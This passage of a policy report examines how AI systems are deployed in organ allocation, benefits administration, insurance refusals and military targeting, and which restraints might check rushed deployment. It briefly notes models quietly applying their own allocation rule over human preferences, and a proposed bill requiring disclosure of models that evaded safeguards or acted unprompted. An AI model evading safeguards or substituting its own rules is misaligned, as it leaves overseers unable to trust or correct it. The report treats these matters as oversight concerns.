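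The models' answers also varied less than people's. About 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of the models' answers. A hospital that used one model for every case would almost eliminate the minority view from its decisions.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in all kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. The models chose other ways of declining to decide, such as "I need more information", hardly more often. This matters for decision support because a doctor who sees a firm recommendation cannot tell that the case was close.

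The table shows how often four of the models changed their preferred patient when only the presentation changed.

| Model | Patients in reverse order | Questions in a different order | No memory of earlier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the changes were in pairs of patients with different numbers of dependents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most recent of the four models, never changed its choice. This fault may therefore disappear as models improve, though a consistent model can still rank patients by the wrong criteria.

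The finding about coin flips does not hold for all models and questions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the test, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a habit, such as heavy drinking, that might have contributed to the kidney disease. Models and people rated that patient almost equally responsible for the habit (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale). Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually left the choice to chance. Extended reasoning, if anything, made the models more likely to leave it to chance.

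Newer models alone may not explain the difference between the two studies. In the 14 pairs, drinking was one of three traits, whereas Hosseini and colleagues told the models outright that the other patient had received the kidney because of the habit, which made the question of blame hard to overlook. A model that recommends a lottery nearly every time is applying its own rule that blame should not count, rather than failing to decide. Many doctors would agree with that rule, but a hospital should adopt it openly rather than discover that its software already applies it.

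*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) similarly reports that 11 models, when choosing between principles of medical ethics, consistently put justice ahead of the others, such as helping the patient or avoiding harm. The models mostly treated justice as equal distribution, and less often as distribution according to need. If ten patients each need five doses of a drug and there are only ten doses, equal distribution gives everyone one dose and may cure nobody.

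### Ranking a waiting list

Transplant centres have to rank many candidates. Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on records from the American transplant network. They first asked the models whether a kidney suited a candidate, a question with a right answer. A kidney counted as suitable if the donor and candidate had compatible blood types, heights within 12.5 centimetres of each other and weights within 15 kilograms.

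The models were right 69 to 78 percent of the time without these criteria and 80 to 88 percent of the time with them. Claude never approved an unsuitable pair but missed half of the suitable ones. The test covered only 25 pairs, and current models would probably do much better. But a few lines of ordinary code would have got every pair right, so a language model is the wrong tool for this step.

Murray and colleagues then gave the models 20 kidneys, each with 15 suitable candidates, and asked them to choose one candidate or rank all 15. When the records left out medical details such as blood type, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the list, and Gemini chose men more often than theirs. With all the details included, the choices were closer to proportional. These results don't show which choices were fairer, because one group may have waited longer or been sicker,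 and the study had no human comparison group.

When the models ranked candidates for one kidney, they tended to put those who lived near the donor at the top. They ranked two candidates with blood type AB low, apparently because such patients can accept a kidney of any blood type and so have more chances. One of the two had waited 682 days, among the longest on the list, and that candidate's rank changed from run to run. A real patient in that situation would be offered a kidney earlier or later depending on which run the hospital used.

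Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, propose two measures that would reveal such problems before a launch. They have a model compare cases two at a time. If it puts household A above B, B above C, and C above A, no ranking can respect all three answers. The consistency score is

consistency = 1 − (number of such loops ÷ largest possible number)

Five households form ten groups of three, and at most five of those groups can be loops, so one loop gives a score of 0.8. A model that chose at random would score close to zero on a long list.

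The other measure compares two complete runs. It takes the number of pairs that both runs put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Five households make ten pairs, so two runs that disagree on two of them score (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that shuffled the households at random and then answered every question according to that order would produce no loops, but its next run would give a different ranking. Pokharel and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on services for homeless people and on emergency-room triage. Llama always had the fewest loops, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. An agency that looked at only one measure might choose the wrong model. It would also have to check separately for bias that is the same in every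 run, because neither measure detects it.

### The Colorado trial

Experiments with imaginary patients can't show whether a model would help real staff. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial at Colorado's unemployment office, which used real past claims (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). The model suggested topics and drafted questions, but didn't decide who got benefits. The questions were for officials to send to workers who had quit their jobs, or to their employers, because the reason for leaving affects whether a worker qualifies.

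Eight officials worked on 200 claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. The researchers gave each claim to four officials, two with the tool and two without. Six reviewers from the office then compared the resulting 788 drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight officials called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers saw no clear improvement in quality. The tool sped up some easy claims, but on complicated ones the officials spent the time it saved on editing. Questionnaires also grew from 3.8 to 4.3 questions.

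Without the control group, a seller could have made the same tool look like a success. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the office had originally sent out in 54 percent of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31 percent. Many agencies would have bought a tool with happy users and better results than the old records. But reviewers also preferred the work of officials without the tool to the originals, by 56 to 26 percent. Those officials may have been more skilled than average, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they were in a trial.

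Magesh and colleagues used a small Llama 3 model in the trial because it could run on the office's own secure system, which claims data could not leave. A current model might do better. The officials also had no backlog, and the tool might help more in a crisis with many inexperienced staff. Two officials said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and they did write clearly better questionnaires with it, but two people are too few to rely on.

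The researchers planned the trial for at least five weeks and extended it by a few more. Preparing the data and software took additional work, but such a comparison need not delay a purchase for long. An agency that skips it to meet a deadline saves a month or two but may pay for software that does nothing.

### Formulas that people can challenge

Public bodies already ration many scarce goods by formula. For example, the score that the American transplant network introduced for lungs in 2023 gave 25 percent of the weight to medical urgency and 25 percent to expected survival after the transplant. A patient group that thinks urgency should count for more can propose a different number. A language model also gives some weight to urgency, but nobody can look that weight up, and it may change with the next version of the model or the order in which the patients are listed.

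A published formula can still be unfair or inaccurate. Pokharel and colleagues describe the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American communities used for years to rank homeless people for housing. Researchers found it racially biased and poor at predicting outcomes, and it has since fallen out of favour. They could test it because everyone received the same questions and the same points for the same answers. An agency can test a language model in a similar way, but only if the supplier gives access to the exact version in use and doesn't replace it during the test.

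Dickerson and colleagues also compared language models with a simpler method. They trained four open models on choices that 132 people had made about who should get a kidney, then had the models predict further choices by the same people. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent. A decision tree, which is a chart of simple questions that lead to an answer, reached 78 percent with the same data. A hospital could print the tree on a page for patients to read and dispute, so using the language model in this case would have made the decision harder to challenge without making it more accurate.

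A language model may still help with work around the formula, such as finding a missing test result in a patient's notes. Duke University's health innovation institute announced in 2024 that it would explore language models for organ allocation, according to Murray and colleagues, but this is not evidence of live use. None of these studies names a transplant network, hospital or drug programme that lets a general-purpose model decide who gets an organ, a scarce medicine or an intensive care bed.

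## Whether wars, states and budgets explain the speed better

Governments usually set the date when AI went into use quickly in weapons, medical care and food aid. The Pentagon wanted new models within 30 days of their release, CMS would not postpone its Medicare test, and Congress threatened to charge states large sums for errors in food aid. A sceptic could conclude that markets matter little, and that war, rivalry between countries and public budgets explain most of the speed.

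### Too little money for an arms race

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, has made the best-known argument against the idea of an AI arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more roughly equal rivals raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Spending on military AI was far too small to raise growth that much. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

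Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the share was about 1 percent. He calls the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition". Both armies can get roughly the same models, so the advantage goes to the one that finds better uses for them. Scharre thought the American military was five to ten years behind the AI frontier, so a laboratory's lead of six to twelve months would not matter to it.

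The five-year lag may describe most of the Pentagon, but it doesn't describe the Maven targeting system, in which American forces were using Claude in a war four months after the interview. If the lag held everywhere, competition between American laboratories would probably hardly affect weapons either, because releasing a model a month earlier would make little difference to an army that needs five years to adopt it.

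A share of the budget is also a poor measure of general-purpose AI, because investors and commercial customers pay to develop it. The four contracts that the Pentagon signed with AI laboratories in July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of it in one year, that would have been less than 0.1 percent of its 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion. Scharre noted in 2021 that private companies made most of the investment in AI and that little of it went into weapons, which he took as further evidence against an arms race. That was reasonable at the time, but an army can now add a model built for office work to its targeting software for little more than the cost of connecting it, so low military spending may be partly a result of the commercial race.

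Spending on drones may soon pass Wallace's threshold. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, an office for autonomous drones, up from $225.9 million. The Pentagon's whole request was 42 percent larger than its current budget. But this was only a request, and from only one country, and many drones don't need AI. Most of DAWG's money also depended on a separate budget bill, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Novelly's *‘A terrible risk’* (2026) reports that by June, senators who oversee military spending doubted that such a bill would pass.

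### When leaders believe in a race

Leaders who believe they are in a race may cut testing to field a system before their rivals, even if they are wrong, so Scharre does not conclude that military AI is safe.

His best-documented example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Because of schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had been "more important than making sure we'd done all the testing we could". Nobody has published so complete a record of the planned tests, the completed tests, the harm and the reason for the haste for a general-purpose model in a weapon. The Osprey case involved neither a foreign rival nor a competing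 bidder, so it shows that a budget deadline alone can cause the kind of haste that critics blame on markets.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on the rivalry between the United States and China, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners, and that this is already visible in commercial AI. Sarah Kreps is less worried about speed. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither country knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race could shorten that period.

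Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why such beliefs are hard to correct. Civilian and military AI are often so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. These papers are about AGI and the risk of war, so they help explain the mood in which governments buy AI, but not the timing of a particular purchase.

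A commercial product can create that mood. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it claimed that training had cost $6 million, a figure that left out most of the real costs. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* describes how the release shook the belief that China was years behind, and warns that the United States might speed up its military AI in response. If it did, the launch would have intensified a rivalry between states, and it would be wrong to treat either the launch or the rivalry as the only real cause.

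### Ukraine and its many drone makers

Ukraine and the United States both have many small companies competing to sell cheap attack drones, but Ukraine seems to be getting them much faster. This suggests that rivalry between sellers is not the main cause of speed. The Ukrainian company SkyFall reportedly makes about nine times as many drones in a month as the eleven winners of the first American contest together delivered in more than five months. The American ban on Chinese parts explains some of the gap. Need probably explains much of the rest, because Ukraine is fighting a war for its survival and uses up drones every day.

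Fast deployment is also less risky in Ukraine, because soldiers can tell a maker within days whether a drone works. Units earn points for confirmed hits, and since 2025 they have been able to spend those points on drones they choose from an online market. A company whose drones keep failing will soon lose customers. Combat therefore replaces some of the missing tests, but only for qualities that earn points, as in the American contests.

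The war in Ukraine offers much less evidence about general-purpose AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that people still flew most of the drones there by remote control, and that the drones did not really work together. So by October 2025, desperate need and a crowded market had put tens of thousands of drones at the front, but machines mostly did not choose the targets. Scharre thinks armies ultimately adopt what works on the battlefield, and full autonomy may not have worked well enough.

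### China and orders from the top

China's government directs military purchasing and has invested billions in AI research, while private companies build some of the country's best models. According to Project Ploughshares, Chinese military analysts have claimed that DeepSeek's models can already do many military jobs. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from Chinese army bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. A tender shows that the army wants something, but not that it has tested or fielded it.

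Scharre fears that China's army may take more risks with AI than the American army because it feels behind. If the country's leader ordered it to deploy a drone with a high failure rate, it might obey. That would count against the idea that haste comes mainly from companies competing for army contracts, because the Chinese army should then be the more careful of the two. But this is a worry rather than a finding, and Scharre also hears "healthy scepticism" about AI from Chinese officers. Outsiders can't tell which army is hastier without test records from both.

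China doesn't show what would happen without markets, either. DeepSeek developed its models in competition with American companies, and that competition made them cheap and capable enough for the army to use. The Chinese case still suggests that an army can become interested in language models without a Western-style contest for its contracts.

### Whether fewer rivals means slower fielding

In the American cases, deployment was fast or on schedule even where only one company supplied the service. General-purpose AI entered targeting software while Claude was the only language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic may have hurried because it expected rivals, but no published document shows this. Palantir had no competitor for Maven itself, yet use of Maven still grew quickly. CMS also kept to its launch date in Ohio, where only one company was reviewing care.

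Grok's deployment fits the commercial explanation better. Several laboratories could supply a model, and less than four months passed between news of xAI's deal and a sworn statement that Grok had been used in combat. But the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and went to war within a week of the news of xAI's deal, so the effect of having more suppliers can't be separated from the effects of the break and the war. On this evidence, deployment isn't reliably slower where there are fewer rivals.

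### A new command, and who advises it

The Pentagon's latest plans for drones came from its own leaders. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting, and said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In April, a Pentagon official had also pointed to Ukraine when explaining the request for more drone money (DefenseScoop, 2026).

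Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to propose a commander to the president by 7 January and have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. There is no sign that a seller set these dates.

Sellers do have a say in what the Pentagon will want later. In the same speech Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. The three co-directors he named are Newt Gingrich, a politician; Elon Musk, whose company supplies Grok; and Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone maker Anduril. When companies help decide what the military needs, military demand is no longer a separate cause to weigh against commercial pressure.

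Erskine and Miller argue in *Computer says, “war”* (2026) that large American technology companies now take part in the military competition themselves. In late 2024, for example, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on air defence, and Scale AI offered a version of Meta's Llama model for planning military operations. Both steps came more than a year before Hegseth's 30-day requirement, so the companies weren't simply obeying it. The dates don't show whether the companies or the Pentagon approached the other first.

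### Late and rushed at once

Much of the evidence suggests that American agencies adopt technology too slowly. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, calls the Pentagon "alarmingly slow". Major weapons programmes are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver anything usable. After eight years of work on augmented-reality headsets, the Army is putting nearly 10,000 of them into storage because they don't meet soldiers' needs. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled control software for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticises the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology.

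Strong demand from leaders doesn't guarantee speed. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap drones against China. By 2025 it was "limping along" without steady funding or a permanent home, according to an opinion article in Defense One (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the program struggled to meet its targets and that the *Wall Street Journal* had revealed a series of test failures. The Pentagon replaced it with DAWG in late 2025.

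AI use has grown quickly but unevenly across civilian agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. But Fortune (2026) reports a Brookings finding that five large agencies accounted for more than half of the total over three years. Brookings attributed slower adoption at the other agencies to staff shortages, a cautious culture, purchasing and funding problems, and low public trust.

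Office software spread much faster. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that the platform had more than a million users within about two months. Posters at the Pentagon told employees they were "highly encouraged" to use it, so the user count partly reflects obedience. In April 2026 an official said staff had created 100,000 AI agents on the platform, according to DefenseScoop (2026), but a month later the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress there were "more than 60,000". Staff may have abandoned many of them, or the two officials may have counted differently. Neither number shows how many agents do useful work.

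A technology can be adopted slowly and still be tested carelessly. Scharre points out that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from idea to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. GAO explains that budget rules encourage this because a programme that doesn't commit its money quickly may lose it to another. Officials therefore sign large development contracts before they know whether the design works. Funding and security approval for a language model could similarly take a year and be followed by one week of testing on its actual task.

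An audit of Maven might help, but it is classified. On 29 June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began to check whether officials had acted on earlier recommendations about AI. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists an evaluation, dated 10 February, of how the satellite intelligence agency had integrated Maven. The war with Iran, Maven's biggest test, began 18 days later. Auditors had evidently asked for changes, but the public doesn't know whether these concerned accuracy, training or paperwork.

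### Buying software because it works

Armies and agencies may also adopt AI quickly because it helps them. If so, they would likely keep a good tool after the seller leaves and drop a bad one even after paying for it. New York City kept its checker for food-aid cases after cancelling McKinsey's contract, and the Army is shelving its headsets. Maven's labour savings in exercises also fit this explanation.

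However, buyers can misjudge how useful a tool is. The officials in the Colorado trial liked a tool that saved them almost no time. A tool can also be useful to the buyer but unreliable for the people it affects, so usefulness can explain why buyers adopt a system too early, as well as why they adopt it at all.

Usefulness also depends partly on competition. If Maven's users did come to prefer other models to Claude, as the Pentagon's technology chief said, they got better tools because several laboratories were trying to outdo each other.

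### Four causes side by side

The table rates how well each cause explains the speed of four deployments. "Strong" means a document, a payment rule or the order of events links the cause to the pace. "Weak" means the evidence suggests the cause made little difference. "Unknown" means the published evidence is not enough to tell. State demand is what a government wants for its own reasons, such as winning a war or clearing a backlog. Budget rules are penalties, deadlines and conditions attached to public money.

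Of these systems, only Grok is certainly a general-purpose model. Attack drones mostly use narrow models, and the type of AI used in WISeR (CMS's Medicare test) and in most of the tools for SNAP food aid is undisclosed. Rivalry between sellers is a strong explanation of the speed only for the drone contests, which the Pentagon designed to make companies compete.

| Case | Rivalry between sellers | State demand | Budget rules | Usefulness |
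|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in Maven | Unknown: rivals made Claude replaceable, but no record shows that xAI offered less testing to win | Strong: the Pentagon was at war and had just banned Claude | Weak: xAI's contract was already seven months old, and no spending deadline is known | Unknown: users reportedly found Grok fast, but nobody has published its error rate |
| Drone contests | Strong: rankings decide orders, and early delivery can earn more | Strong: the Pentagon created the contests and wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027 | Weak: the programme has $1.1 billion, but no funding deadline is known to have set the pace | Strong: cheap drones had already proved themselves in Ukraine |
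| WISeR | Weak: each company has a state to itself, though all competed for a place | Strong: CMS kept its launch date despite a warning from the company in Ohio | Unknown: the test is meant to save money, but no budget rule is known to have fixed the date | Weak: some of the software was unfinished at launch |
| SNAP tools | Weak: no launch date is known to have moved because of a competitor | Unknown: states are short of staff, but the penalty hides what they would have bought anyway | Strong: officials in Michigan named the new federal penalty as a reason | Unknown: states have not published error rates for the tools |

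## Choosing a restraint and checking that it works

Governments determined the speed of deployment in most of the cases so far, so a rule that binds only the sellers will often fail to address the cause. Someone choosing a restraint should first find out who decided to cut the testing short. If a company dropped a test to beat a rival, a limit on all companies can help, but if an agency refused to move a launch date, only that agency or the legislature above it can change the date.

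A restraint has to break at least one of the claim's four links: the seller gains from being early, that gain changes what the seller offers or the buyer accepts, the AI is used earlier or with less testing, and harm results.

| Restraint | Who can impose it | Link it breaks | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use limits in contracts | Company | What the seller offers | A rival supplies the same use within months |
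| Industry pledge | Companies together | What the seller offers | Testing time shrinks after a rival's launch |
| Test before use | Buyer | Less testing | Waivers become routine, or the version in use is not the one tested |
| Reporting duties | Buyer or legislature | Harm, by exposing faults early | Users find faults that the supplier never reported |
| Payment that ignores the outcome | Buyer | The seller's gain | Time per case falls while reversals rise |
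| Clinician decides refusals | Legislature | Harm | Clinicians confirm nearly everything the software proposes |
| Liability | Legislature and courts | The seller's gain | Companies pay claims but leave the software unchanged |
| International weapons rules | States | Early use | The states with the most advanced weapons stay out |

### Promises by companies

A contractual limit on use works only if the company can detect a breach and the customer can't get the same thing from another supplier. Anthropic's limits on Claude met neither condition, since the company couldn't see what the military asked the model and the Pentagon found other suppliers. A joint pledge by suppliers can solve the second problem, because signatories that keep it don't lose business to one another.

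One such pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeping models from hacking into other systems.
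2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Gan points out that the companies don't have to publish the audit results. In Gan's model, audits that make safety research more productive also lead the laboratories to race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

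For weapons and rationing, the accord's limited scope is a bigger weakness than its lack of penalties. The audits, like the laboratories' own safety tests, needn't measure how often a model picks the wrong target or wrongly refuses care. Palantir, Anduril and the companies that review care for Medicare did not sign the accord. It could still help a buyer who makes the auditor's report a condition of the contract and asks for an extra test on the buyer's own task.

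### What a buyer can require

A buyer can break the third link directly by keeping a system out of use until it passes a test. Every bidder faces the same test, so none gains by skipping it. The Pentagon's drone contests suggest that sellers will improve what a buyer measures, and the trial at Colorado's unemployment office shows that a test can reveal that a tool is of little use.

The test needs enough cases to show that the error rate is acceptably low. If a system's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, that chance drops just below 5 percent at 299 cases, so a buyer who sees 299 cases without an error can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The buyer should draw the cases at random from its own files, and the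 seller should not see them in advance.

A requirement to pass a test before deployment fails when officials can waive it, and the Pentagon's new board can waive any requirement not fixed by law. It also fails when the supplier updates the model after the test. A contract can deal with updates by naming the approved version and requiring the buyer to repeat the test before switching to a new one.

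Reporting duties are weaker, because they start after the purchase. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed such duties in October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains that the bill covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to

- tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who can access their models, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted,
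- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate,
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of recognising that they are serious.

The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations. None of the duties Vincent describes requires a model to pass a test before use, and most concern spies and theft more than wrong targets. A company that looks less hard for faults will have fewer to report, so an empty record may be a reason for concern. The Pentagon could check by comparing each company's reports with the faults that Pentagon users find.

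How a company is paid matters most where a refusal saves money. CMS pays the companies in its Medicare test a share of what each refusal saves. Paying the same fee for every review, whatever the outcome, would remove the gain from refusing. But a flat fee rewards companies for reading less of each file, so CMS would have to check a random sample of decisions.

A buyer that insists on paying by results needs a heavy penalty for mistakes. Suppose a refusal that stands earns the company $2,250, and doctors get 10 percent of wrong refusals overturned. The penalty for each overturned refusal would have to exceed $20,250 (0.9 × $2,250 ÷ 0.1) before wrong refusals lost the company money. If random audits raised the share overturned to 50 percent, the penalty would only have to exceed $2,250. Catching more mistakes is probably easier than persuading a company to accept the larger penalty.

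Buyers can set rules for AI without waiting for a legislature to regulate the whole market. In September 2026 Connecticut announced AI rules for the insurers that handle its state employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A large private employer could write similar rules into its insurance contract.

### Laws on who may refuse care

Of 93 American insurers surveyed, 84 percent used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorization, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Many states have responded with laws that allow only a person to refuse a request. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four states passed such laws in 2025, including Arizona, which requires a health professional to review a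 request independently before the insurer refuses it.

These laws differ in their wording and in what outsiders can learn from them. The table draws on the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* for Utah and Washington, and a summary by the American Medical Association for Texas.

| State | Rule for refusals on medical grounds | Information it produces |
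|---|---|---|
| Colorado (from January 2027) | A clinician must review and approve the refusal; AI output alone is not enough | Audit logs, and a statement to regulators of where the insurer uses AI |
| Texas | An automated system may not make the decision "wholly or partly" | The regulator may inspect the tool |
| Utah (from January 2027) | The reviewer must use independent medical judgment | Published approval and refusal statistics |
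| Washington (since June 2026) | Only a licensed professional may refuse | Annual reports on refusals in which AI played a part |

A Colorado insurer could technically comply by having a doctor click "approve" on a refusal the software had drafted. The Texas wording seems to rule that out, but it is harder to apply, because software that sorts requests into likely approvals and doubtful cases has arguably made part of the decision about the doubtful ones. Iowa openly lets AI do the first review but requires a qualified reviewer to make any refusal, according to National Law Review. Utah's statistics may be the most useful of these approaches, because they let anyone notice when an insurer's refusals suddenly increase.

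Several of these laws are months old or not yet in force, so their effect on patients is unknown. But the early results of physicians' reviews in Medicare's Texas test are encouraging.

The biggest gap is in who the laws cover. Most American workers with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself. ERISA, the federal employee benefits law, exempts these plans from most state insurance rules and would probably override state AI laws too, according to KFF. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, while leaving general consumer protection to the states. A limit on AI refusals could survive or fail depending on whether it counts as consumer protection. A regulator should therefore first find out how many patients a rule would reach.

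Liability could reach further, because it makes a company pay for its errors whatever process it followed. The Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically refusing claims in bulk without looking at each one, and the company settled and set up a fund for the patients. But individual patients have had much less success. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, describes how ERISA offers very limited remedies and also overrides state law. A patient who wins can usually recover the refused benefit but not compensation for going without it. An insurer that loses therefore pays roughly what it already owed, which does little to discourage further wrong refusals.

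Developers may be even harder to hold liable, since the administration also wants to stop states from penalising them when third parties use their models unlawfully. Shifting all the liability to the user makes sense if the user could have found the fault, but it makes less sense for a general-purpose model that the supplier can change at any time and the hospital or insurer can't examine.

Under the EU's AI Act, software that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, including health care, is classed as high-risk and carries duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this kind of software. A European agency can put the same duties in its contracts now. The act doesn't cover systems used only for military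 purposes.

### Two years to draft rules for weapons

A common rule for weapons would have to bind states, because an army that holds back from deploying AI may worry more about its enemies than about pressure from sellers. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the talks to determine which weapons to forbid and which to regulate.

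Most of the countries wanted a binding agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference fell short of a mandate for a treaty because the convention works by consensus and the United States and Russia opposed one. The result's legal force is still undecided. Voluntary agreements have recently lost support too. Hiebert reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel were not among them.

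Even a binding treaty might miss most of the general-purpose AI now in military use. If it covers only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, it won't apply to a language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve. But the experts' draft text of May 2025 asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The treaty's effect on systems like Maven will depend more on whether the final text keeps that duty and extends it to targeting software than on how it defines an autonomous weapon.

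### How often people catch the software's mistakes

Nearly every restraint on AI in weapons and medical care includes human review. Its value depends on how often reviewers notice when the software is wrong, and researchers have measured this mostly among doctors.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises one of the clearest experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

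| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30 percent of them wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product would mislead its users. But the first ten cases resemble a polished sales demonstration, and a buyer should worry about how well that worked.

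A second experiment found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in about 7 percent of consultations, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent. The mammogram results look less extreme when they are also measured as a share of all cases. Since 30 percent of the suggestions in that study were wrong, the fall in accuracy amounts to about 18 percent of all 40 cases for the inexperienced radiologists and 11 percent for the very experienced.

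In a group of experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The four that found none all used experts doing tasks similar to their usual work. Officers and nurses may therefore be more careful than the most alarming studies suggest, but only if they have time and a reason to care.

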